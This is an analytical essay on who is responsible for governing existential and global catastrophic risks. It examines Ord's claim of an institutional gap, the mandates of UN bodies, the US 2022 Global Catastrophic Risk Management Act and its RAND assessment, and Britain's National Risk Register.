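# Who Is Responsible for Protecting Humanity's Long-Term Future? The Institutional Gap over Existential Risk

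## What would it mean to be responsible for humanity's long-term potential?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose almost all of its potential by ending up in a very bad condition. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, large asteroids and advanced artificial intelligence. Governments and international organisations already work on most of these dangers individually. *The Precipice* (2020), by Toby Ord, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known work on the subject. That same year, Ord claimed that nobody is responsible for protecting humanity's future as a whole.

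Whether Ord is right depends on what needs protecting and what "responsible" means. A health ministry that stockpiles vaccines protects the future in some sense, and so does a treaty that cuts the number of nuclear warheads.

### An old worry with a recent name

Physicists were among the first to worry about humanity's future. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review commissioned by the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, points to Einstein, Oppenheimer and Szilard, who were uneasy about where nuclear physics was leading. In 1979 the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that modern technology gives the living power over whether anyone lives after them, and that this power brings a duty to keep human life going. The journalist Jonathan Schell made a similar case about nuclear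 weapons in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), arguing that a full-scale war could kill the living and prevent all future generations from existing. The astronomer Carl Sagan took up the theme a year later. As Ord retold it to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sagan thought humanity's power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that philosophers discussed these concerns as "nuclear ethics", and that the discussion faded when the Cold War ended.

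Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, coined the term "existential risk" in 2002. His definition, which Sundaram and Mani reproduce, covers any event that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he placed risks on a grid by scope (from one person up to all generations) and severity, with existential risks at the far end of both.

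Ord more briefly defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", and an existential risk as one that threatens such destruction. Long-term potential means the set of futures still open to humanity, including all later generations. In *The Precipice*, Ord sorts the ways of losing this potential by the outcome that becomes permanent: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). An example of unrecoverable dystopia would be a small group using advanced surveillance and lie detection to oppress everyone else forever.

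A failure to achieve humanity's potential is an existential catastrophe only if it can't be reversed. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that if humanity followed a bad path for millions of years but could turn back at any time, it would have failed to achieve its potential but not suffered an existential catastrophe. So a guardian of long-term potential would only need to keep good futures available, and would leave the choice among them to others.

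The word "potential" still carries a view about what is valuable. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, uses what it calls the "Techno-Utopian Approach" as an example of how moral values enter risk analysis and can lead to conclusions that, from another perspective, seem to increase catastrophic risk. For example, Bostrom's 2002 paper has a category called "crunches" for futures in which human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", which many people would not regard as a disaster. This objection applies to any mandate that names "potential" without specifying further. It is much weaker against a mandate to prevent extinction or the permanent end of civilisation, which almost every moral outlook counts as terrible. Sundaram and Mani use a narrower definition of this kind for their UN readers, covering extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. This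 wording is probably safer for an institution's founding text, though it leaves out permanent tyranny.

### Two pandemics

Global catastrophic risk is a wider category that includes worldwide disasters from which humanity might recover. Researchers disagree about where it starts. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. The Global Challenges Foundation proposed the deaths of a tenth of the world's population in 2016, and Luke Kemp and colleagues raised this to a quarter in 2022, adding severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Sundaram and Mani, who collect these thresholds, find the numbers arbitrary but adopt the tenth. The choice affects which disasters count. Covid-19 killed 7 million people by the official count and perhaps 20 million in all, so it passes the threshold of 10 million deaths only on the higher estimates and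 falls far short of a tenth of today's population, which is about 800 million.

The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and about a tenth of the people then alive, according to Ord's essay for UNDP's *The next frontier* (2020). (Sundaram and Mani give more than half of the world's population, which looks like an estimate for Europe alone.) Even so, Europe did not collapse. In a text on pandemics reposted as *Existential risk and future of humanity* (2020), Ord infers that civilisation would probably survive a similar death rate even if it were global. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since medieval villages mostly fed themselves and modern cities cannot. If it is right, a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be horrific but would leave humanity's long-term potential largely intact.

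Suppose that someone designs a pathogen to kill as many people as possible, and succeeds. Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel have proposed a general sequence for human extinction that fits this case. First, a trigger event causes crucial global institutions to collapse, including food and health systems, and the population falls fast through starvation and uncontrolled disease. Then the technological base collapses, and the survivors live in separate enclaves. In the last phase, the enclaves cannot adapt, and natural disasters kill the remaining people. The death toll is about ten times that of the Black Death as a share of humanity, but the loss also includes everyone who would have lived afterwards. Nobody would be left to learn from the catastrophe, and "Humanity mostly learns through trial and error", as Ord told Axios in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic*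 (2020).

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. The gap arises because evolution favours lethality only where it helps a germ spread, whereas a weapon designer may be aiming to kill. Sundaram and Mani seem right to object that Ord never explains the mechanism by which a pandemic would cause extinction. Tonn and Stiefel's sequence outlines such a mechanism, but it isn't evidence that any real pathogen could set it going.

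### The claim

Ord's essay was a signed contribution to the UN Development Programme's 2020 Human Development Report, which the programme says does not represent its official position or that of UN member states. Ord argues that most nations feel minimising existential risk is outside their usual responsibilities. Yet they "have not officially passed this responsibility up to the international level" by giving an international institution the key tasks of monitoring, assessing or minimising such risks. He concludes that responsibility for protecting humanity's long-term potential "thus falls through the cracks between the ..."

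Ord makes the same observation in an anecdote in *The Precipice*, which Bayesian Investor's 2020 review of the book reproduces. When he raised existential risk with senior politicians and civil servants, they were often deeply concerned but also felt that the subject was "above my pay grade".

The claim that no institution is responsible for humanity's long-term potential would be false if a national government had taken on the whole task of protecting it, or if states had handed that task to an international body. Institutions that deal with single hazards, however well, do not refute the claim. Ord told the Future of Humanity Institute when the essay came out that the UN already engages a lot with individual risks, such as nuclear and biological ones, but less with existential risk as a whole. The essay argues for attention to the whole because new technologies keep adding risks, and it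 becomes harder and harder to rely on a separate community of experts to handle each one. Ord also offers reasons why states have neglected the task, including the temptation to let other countries pay.

### Mandate, duty and accountability

"Responsibility" in Ord's sentence could mean a mandate, a duty, or accountability. A mandate is a task that someone has formally assigned to an institution, along with the authority to carry it out. A duty is a moral or legal obligation, and it can bind people who have no assignment. Accountability means having to answer to someone for how the task went.

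The law might require a health ministry to plan for pandemic influenza without mentioning pathogens that could end civilisation. The ministry would then buy antiviral drugs, count hospital beds and run exercises, all on the assumption that most patients would recover and the rest of the state would keep working.

The ministry's mandate therefore covers only influenza. An official who spent the antiviral budget on seed stores and sealed refuges would exceed that mandate, even if the purchases were sensible.

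It is less clear who has a duty here. A government that knows of a threat to all its citizens surely ought to act, and the health ministry is an obvious place to start. But the defence ministry, funders of biological research and every other country's government share that obligation, and each can reasonably wait for the rest. Sundaram and Mani think it is almost impossible to say with certainty who has this duty, because no such catastrophe has happened yet; smaller disasters are the only guide, and in those the job mostly falls to the state. Writing a duty down does not settle who acts on it. In 1997 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on the responsibilities of present generations towards future ones. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the declaration was probably a good thing, and that it shows the UN can discuss such matters but that discussion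 need not lead to action.

The two pandemics differ most in accountability. If the influenza plan fails, there will be auditors, a parliamentary inquiry and an election, but nobody will be able to hold an inquiry after civilisation ends. Accountability for existential risk therefore has to come beforehand, with a named person or body answering regularly for how large the risk is and what they are doing about it.

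Ord's claim is mainly about mandates, since "officially passed" and "entrusting" both describe assigning a task. Someone may have a duty without a mandate, but officials are then hard to hold accountable because they can always reply that the matter was never their responsibility.

### Existential security

A mandate also needs a goal. Ord's goal is existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". *What is existential security*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that collects and discusses Ord's passages on the subject, works through the case in which humanity brings existential risk down to 1% per century and holds it there. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls to about 37% after 100 centuries and keeps falling towards zero. On average, humanity would last another 100 centuries, a twentieth of the time *Homo sapiens* has existed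 so far.

Now let the risk shrink by a tenth each century: 1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. These risks add up to only 10% however long the series runs, and the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe comes out at

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.46%.

So the total risk over all time matters, and getting through one century safely does little to secure humanity's long-term potential. The forum post adds the correction that a constant risk would also be acceptable if it were small enough. At 1 in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years is about 1%.

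Ord compares this total to a non-renewable budget that has to last for humanity's whole lifespan. Existential security does not promise prosperity or freedom. In a later UN essay, reprinted in *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, Ord calls it "a return to comparative safety" and sketches the kind of institution it would need.

### What a responsible body would do

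Ord's essay names the tasks of monitoring, assessing and minimising existential risk. In more detail, a body responsible for these tasks would perform six functions, which we can compare with the work of any institution that might already hold that responsibility.

1. Foresee: look for dangers that do not exist yet, such as a laboratory technique that would put a civilisation-ending pathogen within reach of a small group.
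2. Assess: estimate how likely each danger is and how it could become unrecoverable. This means studying vulnerabilities (weaknesses in food supply, for instance) as well as hazards.
3. Warn: tell those with the power to act, early enough and with enough authority that they cannot easily ignore it.
4. Coordinate prevention: get many actors to take the same precaution. Some companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is requesting a dangerous pathogen, and Ord pointed out in 2020 that others did not. A precaution of this kind is worth little until everyone takes it.
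5. Prepare a response: plan for the case in which prevention fails, so that a disaster stays recoverable.
6. Answer for the total risk: report to someone on the sum of all the dangers, and on whether it is rising or falling.

Existential risks are hard to assess, especially those of human making. For natural risks, we can draw on humanity's survival over about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of natural extinction were as high as 1 in 300 per century, the chance of surviving that long would be roughly one in a thousand. In an essay for UNDP, Ord concludes that the natural risk is almost certainly lower than that. We have no comparable record for human-made risks, since 75 years with nuclear weapons is far too short. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 from AI alone, but stresses how uncertain these figures are, and critics call them subjective. One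 of the sharper disputes is about volcanoes, where Ord gives a risk of 1 in 10,000 and Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani argue for one as high as 1 in 6. Ord's figure seems to be the chance that an eruption destroys humanity's potential, while theirs seems to be the chance of an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation. A body responsible for assessing these risks would need to decide which of the two it was planning for.

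The sixth function is the only one that a set of single-hazard agencies cannot perform just by each doing its own work well. If ten agencies each held one hazard to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per century, each could report a small and stable risk. None would report the combined risk, which would be nearly 10% per century if the hazards were independent.

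## Does any international body have the task?

Almost every state belongs to the United Nations, and four of its parts have mandates broad enough to cover different kinds of hazard: the Security Council, the General Assembly, the Secretary-General and the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). Each can perform some of the six functions, but none is accountable for existential risk as a whole.

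### Three candidates in the UN Charter

Article 24 of the UN Charter gives the Security Council "primary responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security". The Council is the most powerful of the four bodies because its decisions can bind every member state and it can authorise sanctions or military force. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) interprets its role as a mandate to reduce and respond to risks from conflict. On that reading, its mandate covers nuclear war and biological attacks, but not supervolcanoes, natural pandemics or an accident with advanced AI.

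The Council can interpret this mandate broadly because it decides what threatens peace. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat, and it could presumably do the same for an asteroid on a collision course. But it can act only once enough members agree that a threat exists. Nobody has given it the task of searching for dangers that do not exist yet, estimating how likely they are, or assessing their combined risk. Any of its five permanent members can also veto a decision, and these are the five states that the Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons. According to Sundaram and Mani, the Council has enforced only the treaty's limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, never the five states' own obligation to disarm.

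The General Assembly has a wider remit and much less power. All 193 member states sit in it, and the Charter lets them discuss anything within the UN's purposes and make recommendations to governments. The Assembly could therefore debate existential risk as a whole and issue a warning, but it can't make states take precautions and has no standing duty to assess the risk. In practice it delegates work to bodies under it, such as the UN Environment Programme, which coordinates the UN's environmental agreements. One database lists about 1,300 environmental agreements between three or more countries. Rhodes and Kemp found that the programme has too few resources and has often struggled with its coordinating role. A mandate to coordinate may therefore achieve little even within one field, and existential risk spans many fields.

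The Secretary-General's clearest power is to warn. Article 99 allows, but does not require, the Secretary-General to bring to the Security Council any matter that may threaten international peace and security. This power is limited to the same subjects as the Council's own mandate. António Guterres, the Secretary-General since 2017, has raised existential risk by name. His 2021 report *Our Common Agenda* includes a call to "better define and identify the extreme, catastrophic and existential risks that we face", which Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) quote at the start of their analysis in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*. His call strongly suggests that no UN body was already doing this work.

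The Secretary-General also chairs the Chief Executives Board, where the heads of the UN's agencies, funds and programmes meet. It is probably the best placed of any standing UN group to consider hazards together, but its job is to keep the agencies consistent with one another, and it has no authority over governments. When Rhodes and Kemp did their research, the Board was still examining whether to build strategic foresight into its work.

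### The disaster-risk office

Of the existing international bodies, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) has the area of work closest to existential risk. It oversees the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, a non-binding agreement for 2015 to 2030 that the UN General Assembly endorsed. Rhodes and Kemp think both the office and the framework focus on natural hazards below the catastrophic scale, and they doubt that UNDRR has a mandate to reduce global catastrophic risk.

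The framework covers large and infrequent disasters as well as small and frequent ones, and man-made hazards as well as natural ones, so an engineered pandemic would fall within its scope. The main problem is how it measures progress. One of its seven targets is to bring the average death rate from disasters in 2020–2030 below that of 2005–2015. Governments can meet this target with flood warnings and stronger buildings, which save many lives. But a catastrophe that has never happened adds no deaths to either average, so a government that made one less likely would get no credit under this target. The framework also leaves the primary responsibility for reducing disaster risk with each state.

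Of the six functions, UNDRR helps with assessing risks, warning of them and preparing a response. It has no authority over the laboratories, arsenals and companies that most human-made existential risk would come from.

The office has begun to study worse disasters. In 2023 it published the briefing note by Stauffer and colleagues, one of whom worked there. They asked experts which of the 302 hazards in a catalogue by UNDRR and the International Science Council could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. They used 254 responses to rank the hazards by how strongly respondents agreed. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, but respondents split 38 to 39 on flash floods. The ten hazards with the most agreement include armed conflict, nuclear winter, deadly pandemics and volcanic gases, but also harmful algal blooms and faults in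 internet-connected devices. Respondents pointed out that climate change and AI were missing from the catalogue, and Stauffer and colleagues added both.

This ranking measures consensus rather than danger. A hazard needed only five responses to qualify, so a few specialists worried about their own subject could have put it on the list. That may be why algal blooms are in the top ten and asteroids are not. The note is better evidence about institutions. Stauffer and colleagues conclude that current systems suit events of known frequency and manageable severity, and are "not fit for purpose" for worst-case scenarios. UNDRR published this frank criticism even though it is the UN's lead office in the field.

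Sundaram and Mani argue that duties are also hard to assign because responsibilities usually depend on the type of hazard, not the size of the disaster. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, applies equally to an attack that kills ten people and one that kills a billion. They add that an institution may not recognise that something within its remit could become catastrophic.

If a pandemic were engineered, the Security Council would probably deal with accusations against the attacker. The World Health Organization (WHO) would lead the medical response, using much the same systems as for a natural outbreak. An attack on crops or livestock would need a different response. UN officials have worked on a framework to coordinate all this, but it is informal and non-binding, and more than a dozen organisations, from Interpol to the Food and Agriculture Organization, have taken part in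 developing it. Covid-19 showed that a leading role may amount to little. WHO advised governments and kept the public informed, but Sundaram and Mani report that it did not count as a duty-bearer, and that national and local governments largely managed the crisis on their own.

### Many regimes and no centre

Rhodes and Kemp made the most thorough attempt so far to find out who governs global catastrophic risks. For each hazard, they listed the main treaties and international organisations, along with the expert networks, campaign groups and companies that do much of the governing where governments do little. They recorded what these arrangements cover and omit. Their survey is meant to be representative, not exhaustive.

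They call each of these clusters a regime complex, a term that the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor applied to climate change in 2011. A regime complex is a set of overlapping treaties and bodies that deal with one problem without a single authority over them. The lack of a central authority does not by itself prove that a task is neglected. Scientists and space agencies, for example, track asteroids quite well through a loose network with a UN committee at its core.

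Rhodes and Kemp also looked for governance of vulnerabilities. They took a list of factors that contributed to the collapse of past civilisations and removed those they had already covered as hazards and those too theoretical to map, which left ecological collapse and inequality. The table gives their main findings, which describe the situation in about 2019.

| Area | What existed | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
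| Nuclear war | Many treaties on prevention, with inspections | Arsenals still large enough for a nuclear winter; very little preparation for the aftermath |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | Broad coverage by health agencies and two weapons conventions | No verification for biological weapons; weak national capacity to contain outbreaks |
| Climate change | Wide coverage of science, emissions and adaptation | No mechanism for tipping points or extreme warming |
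| Asteroids | Good detection and research on deflection | Little preparation for an impact |
| Supervolcanoes | Scientific networks that share observations | No global organisation with a mandate; little preparedness |
| Solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) | A non-binding moratorium | Almost no binding law on research or use |
| AI | Company self-regulation and voluntary principles | No international law on the development of highly capable AI |
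| Unknown risks | Scattered foresight exercises | No established way to identify them |
| Ecological collapse | Effective ozone treaties; fragmented rules elsewhere | Nitrogen, phosphorus, freshwater and airborne particles |
| Inequality | Exchange of tax information and non-binding goals | No direct governance |

Rhodes and Kemp describe solar geoengineering, catastrophic uses of AI, inequality and parts of ecological collapse as largely or completely neglected. International law covers nuclear weapons and climate change, but they judge it inadequate, mostly because the institutions cannot enforce compliance.

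Rhodes and Kemp estimate that a supereruption occurs about once every 17,000 years, and a globally catastrophic asteroid impact about once every several hundred thousand years. Yet supervolcanoes get even less attention from international bodies than asteroids do. This may be partly because we can hope to deflect an asteroid, while nobody knows how to stop an eruption. That would justify spending less on preventing eruptions, but it makes preparing for them more important. No institution has the job of comparing the two hazards and judging whether effort is divided sensibly between them.

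A second pattern, according to Rhodes and Kemp, is that planning for survival and recovery after an asteroid strike, a supervolcanic eruption or a nuclear war falls mostly to the general system for disasters. All three could fill the upper atmosphere with dust, gas or soot, which would dim the sun, cool the planet and ruin harvests. Stauffer and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 5 billion people could die of hunger in a nuclear winter. A plan to feed people without normal harvests would help in all three cases, so it is an obvious job for a body that works across hazards. But the general system, which consists largely of UNDRR, the Sendai Framework and the disaster programmes of other UN agencies, has no plan for such an aftermath, and Rhodes and Kemp do not think it could cope with disasters of this size.

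Overall, they find that no central body has the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them. They acknowledge that they could not assess how far intelligence agencies share information about emerging risks, so some foresight may take place in secret. But secret cooperation would not make anyone publicly accountable for the total risk.

Some of the details, unchanged in the 2024 reprint, are now out of date. Governments have since set up several bodies for AI. In November 2026 they also agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. Rhodes and Kemp had thought that talks on these weapons were unlikely to succeed in the foreseeable future. WHO's member states finished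 negotiating a pandemic agreement in April 2025. Nuclear arms control has weakened: New START, which Sundaram and Mani describe as the last agreement between the United States and Russia to cap their arsenals, expired in February 2026.

Almost all of these changes concern single hazards. Five years after the original mapping, Sundaram and Mani found that governance was still fragmented and organized hazard by hazard. The main change that covers multiple hazards is that the UN now surveys people about global risks.

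### What the UN discusses and what it measures

The UN can discuss existential risks even without a mandate to address them. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN Digital Library for such discussion and found 97 mentions, of which 67 (69%) were about nuclear war. The other 30 covered all other existential risks and existential risk as a category. They conclude that the UN pays too little attention to dangers such as AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes, and they urge member states to press for action on these as they have on nuclear war and asteroids.

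A count of mentions is a rough guide, because officials may work on an extreme danger without calling it existential, and a speech that uses the word may lead to no action. The count also dates from 2020, before Guterres made his appeal. Still, it fits Ord's impression that the UN engages with some individual risks but seldom with existential risk as a whole.

The United Nations (2024) took a broader approach in its first *Global Risk Report*, which Guterres had proposed in *Our Common Agenda*. Between February and May 2024 it surveyed people in government, business, civil society, academia and the UN itself. It kept 1,111 of 1,786 responses and discarded the rest, mostly because they were unfinished. The respondents came from 136 countries, but 46% were from Europe and North America, and only 83 answered as official representatives of UN member states.

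Respondents rated 28 risks on a scale of 1 to 7 for how likely each was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050 and how severe the harm would be. The UN combined the two ratings into an importance score. Inaction on climate change came first, followed by large-scale pollution and false information. Weapons of mass destruction came 16th, and AI and other frontier technologies 17th.

Each respondent also received five of the risks at random and rated how well multilateral institutions could identify them, reduce their likelihood and limit the damage. Respondents rated institutions somewhat higher on identification, with an average of 4.7, than on the other two, which each averaged 4.1. Combined scores ran from 3.6 for space-based events to 4.8 for climate change, with new pandemics at 4.2 and AI at 4.1. Small differences between risks may not be meaningful, since each risk can have received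 only about 200 ratings on average.

Respondents most often chose weak governance or coordination as the obstacle to better risk management. The UN concluded in the report that international institutions often deal with risks in isolation from one another. Guterres then made three commitments: a team to deal with false information that affects the UN's work, standard procedures for responding to complex global shocks, and a second report by the end of 2026. None of these commitments makes anyone responsible for estimating or reducing the total risk.

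For the second report, published in September 2026, the United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries. Large-scale war rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon respondents expected each risk to strike, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). About 36% expected it within a year and 76% within seven years. Respondents thought institutions were least prepared for technological risks, and they ranked AI 24th of the 28 risks for preparedness. According to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), Guterres wrote in the foreword that people now see the institutions as less able to act. Respondents still considered inaction on climate change the most important risk overall and joint action between governments the most effective response.

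The UN presents these results as a snapshot of perceptions, and they differ from an assessment of existential risk in two ways. One is the subject. For the survey, a global risk was anything that would have "a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and the planet". This covers debt crises and rising inequality as well as nuclear weapons, and none of the 28 risks is human extinction or the permanent end of civilisation. A respondent could rate a pandemic as severe without having considered whether anyone would survive it. (The survey's questionnaire, also from the United Nations (2024), contains the caveat that the organisation endorses no single definition of global risk.)

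The other is that perceptions can be wrong. Respondents in 2024 rated institutions as least prepared for space-based events, which include asteroid impacts and solar storms. Yet asteroid detection is one of the few areas where Rhodes and Kemp found good coverage. Respondents rated work on climate change highest, but Rhodes and Kemp found no mechanism there for responding rapidly to a looming tipping point. Respondents may have been judging how much they hear about an institution's work.

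Before the first survey, researchers at the University of Denver used the literature to estimate how likely each candidate risk was to occur by 2050, and studied its potential impact. This work was closer to an assessment than the survey was. The UN used it to choose the 28 risks but based its published rankings on the survey.

Perceptions of risk can also change much faster than the risks themselves. Between 2024 and 2026, the perceived importance of pandemics and other biological risks fell more than that of any other risk, and they dropped out of the top ten in every region. Nothing in the survey shows that an engineered pandemic had become harder to cause. The UN says attention has moved on since Covid-19. allAfrica notes that risks which get less attention often lose funding too, and 86% of respondents already thought funding for risk reduction was too low.

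## Does any national government have the task?

No UN body has the task, but a national government could still have it. The United States has come closest, with a law that explicitly requires officials to assess existential risk.

### The American law of 2022

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a larger defence bill. The Act defines existential risk only as the possibility that humanity dies out, which is narrower than Ord's definition because it omits unrecoverable collapse and permanent tyranny. A second category, global catastrophic risk, covers anything that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The Act lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and emerging technologies as examples. Sundaram and Mani find it unclear how Congress chose them.

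Under the Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) have four main tasks:

1. Assess the risk, together with officials from 16 other parts of the government, and report to Congress by 23 December 2023 and every ten years after that. The report must include expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years.
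2. Add an annex to each of the federal government's interagency emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe.
3. Test that strategy in a national exercise within a year of adding the annex.
4. Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise within another year.

The second task is unusually demanding because planners have to assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely inoperable, and that the armed forces are at war or otherwise unable to help much. A plan for these conditions comes close to the survival and recovery plan that Rhodes and Kemp could not find at the UN.

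But the annex has no deadline, and the deadlines for the exercise and the final report depend on it, so neither would fall due if the department never wrote the annex. The same title of the U.S. Code also denies the Secretary any new authority, except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports, so the Secretary could tell Congress that a type of experiment might end civilisation but could not use the Act to stop it.

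An earlier version of the bill in the U.S. Congress would have placed the work higher in the government. It required the President to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk within 90 days, with the Director of National Intelligence among its members. According to *Senate Report 117-254*, this committee would also have judged whether the plans for keeping the government running were adequate for each risk. The final Act has no such committee and does not list the Director of National Intelligence among the officials to involve. It gives the work to a department and an agency that mostly deal with more ordinary emergencies.

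So the Act covers two of the six functions fairly well, at least on paper: assessing the risk and preparing a response. It partly covers a third function by requiring a report to Congress on the cumulative risk once a decade. It doesn't assign anyone to coordinate prevention.

### The RAND assessment

The department and FEMA commissioned the first assessment from a research centre that the non-profit RAND runs for the department. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) dates the assessment's publication to about the end of October 2024, ten months after the first report to Congress was due.

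*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) summarises unclassified work on six hazards, found by searching research databases. The emerging technologies it covers are AI and synthetic biology, the latter within the chapter on pandemics.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Risk over the next decade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Constant or falling | Clear that they occur; weaker on when, where and global effects |
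| Asteroids and comets | An object about 3 km wide every 10 million years or so | Constant or falling | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Rising | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Rising | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker on tipping points |
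| Pandemics | No single figure | Rising | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones or laboratory accidents |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

These figures imply about a 1 in 500 chance of a supereruption within the Act's 30-year period, and about a 3 in a million chance of an impact by the largest class of asteroid. Willis and colleagues could be fairly precise about the two natural hazards whose risk is not growing, but could say much less about AI and engineered pathogens, the two dangers that Ord rates highest.

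They conclude that overall global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably continue to. But their summary gives no combined figure, although the Act calls for estimates of the cumulative risk, and one part of the methods chapter is headed "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". The omission is understandable, because published estimates for nuclear war alone run from almost nothing to more than 80%, so a total would mostly reflect which estimate the analyst picked. Still, without even a rough range, Congress will find it hard to tell in 2033, when the next report is due, whether the total risk has gone up or down.

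Willis and colleagues recommend that governments develop plans where the evidence is adequate and fund research where it isn't. This is a reasonable way to avoid wasting money, but it could favour asteroids over engineered pandemics for a long time. They partly address this by adding that planners should also adapt to uncertainties that research cannot resolve. However, they consider response and recovery measures "not applicable" to AI, because nobody knows what an AI disaster would look like.

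The assessment includes a notice that its results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy, so no official has had to endorse the contractor's description of the risk.

### American policy since 2025

The second Trump administration calls its approach to disasters "resilience". The executive order that started it, the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), gave the National Security Adviser 90 days to publish a resilience strategy and 240 days to coordinate a National Risk Register. The register is meant to quantify risks, inform the federal budget and be revised at least every four years. In these respects it would be more useful than an assessment every ten years.

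Its scope is much narrower, though, because the order limits it to "natural and malign risks to our national infrastructure, related systems, and their users". Read literally, this excludes accidents, so it might not cover a pathogen that escaped from a laboratory, even though it would cover the same pathogen if terrorists released it.

The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) came out in June, a year late, and the register had not yet appeared. The strategy calls for "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios" and doesn't mention the 2022 Act. Officials could still argue that the Act's hazards are realistic, and the strategy reserves federal effort for events that no state can manage alone, which would surely include a nuclear winter. But an official who wanted to plan for one would have to explain why it was not an extreme scenario,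 even though the Act requires planning for such events.

Meanwhile, FEMA's own future has been in doubt. On the fourth day of his second term, Trump called for the agency to be dissolved in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). FEMA then lost staff and withdrew its strategic plan, which federal law requires it to have. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, warned that the agency was at risk of being unprepared for future disasters, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Government watchdog dings FEMA for staff reductions and lack of planning*. By September 2026 FEMA was rebuilding after a year of upheaval, as Brown (2026) reported in *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*, but states still did not know how much disaster aid to expect. The annex is probably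 not a priority in these conditions, and the department does not appear to have published it.

FEMA's existing tools would not fill the gap. Its National Risk Index scores each American county on 18 common natural hazards, using expected annual losses that FEMA estimates mostly from how often each hazard has occurred in the past. The scores are relative, so a disaster that ruined harvests in every county would barely change the ranking. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026) reports that the department has no plans to update the index's data.

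### How Britain scores its risks

The United Kingdom has no law like the American one, but it assesses risks far more regularly. The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, keeps a classified assessment of threats to the country and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The January 2025 edition covers 89 risks, from terrorist attacks to severe space weather.

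For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they consider plausible. They score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. They assess likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for deliberate attacks, because attackers' intentions and abilities change faster.

This method works well for floods and power cuts but less well for existential risk, at both ends of the scale. The top score for deaths starts at about 1,000, so a disaster that killed 1,001 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed everybody in the country. The register's pandemic scenario, with up to 840,000 deaths, is already hundreds of times above this threshold.

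The lowest score for likelihood covers everything below 0.2%. Ord estimates that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a century. If we spread that chance evenly, it is about 0.17% over five years and 0.07% over two. Even someone who fully accepted Ord's estimate would therefore have to give the scenario the lowest score, the same as events a thousand times less likely. A longer period would fix this, because the chance over 25 years is about 0.8%, which is one category higher.

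Each risk then goes to a lead department, which is responsible for planning, response and recovery. The health department leads on pandemics, for example, and the energy department on failures of the electricity grid. Most countries do less than this. But a risk that isn't on the list has no lead department, and no department is responsible for the risks as a whole. After a nuclear war abroad, the country might face shortages of food, fuel and medicine at the same time. Several departments would each be responsible for part of the problem, and a department responsible for one of the causes would have little reason to plan for consequences in another department's area.

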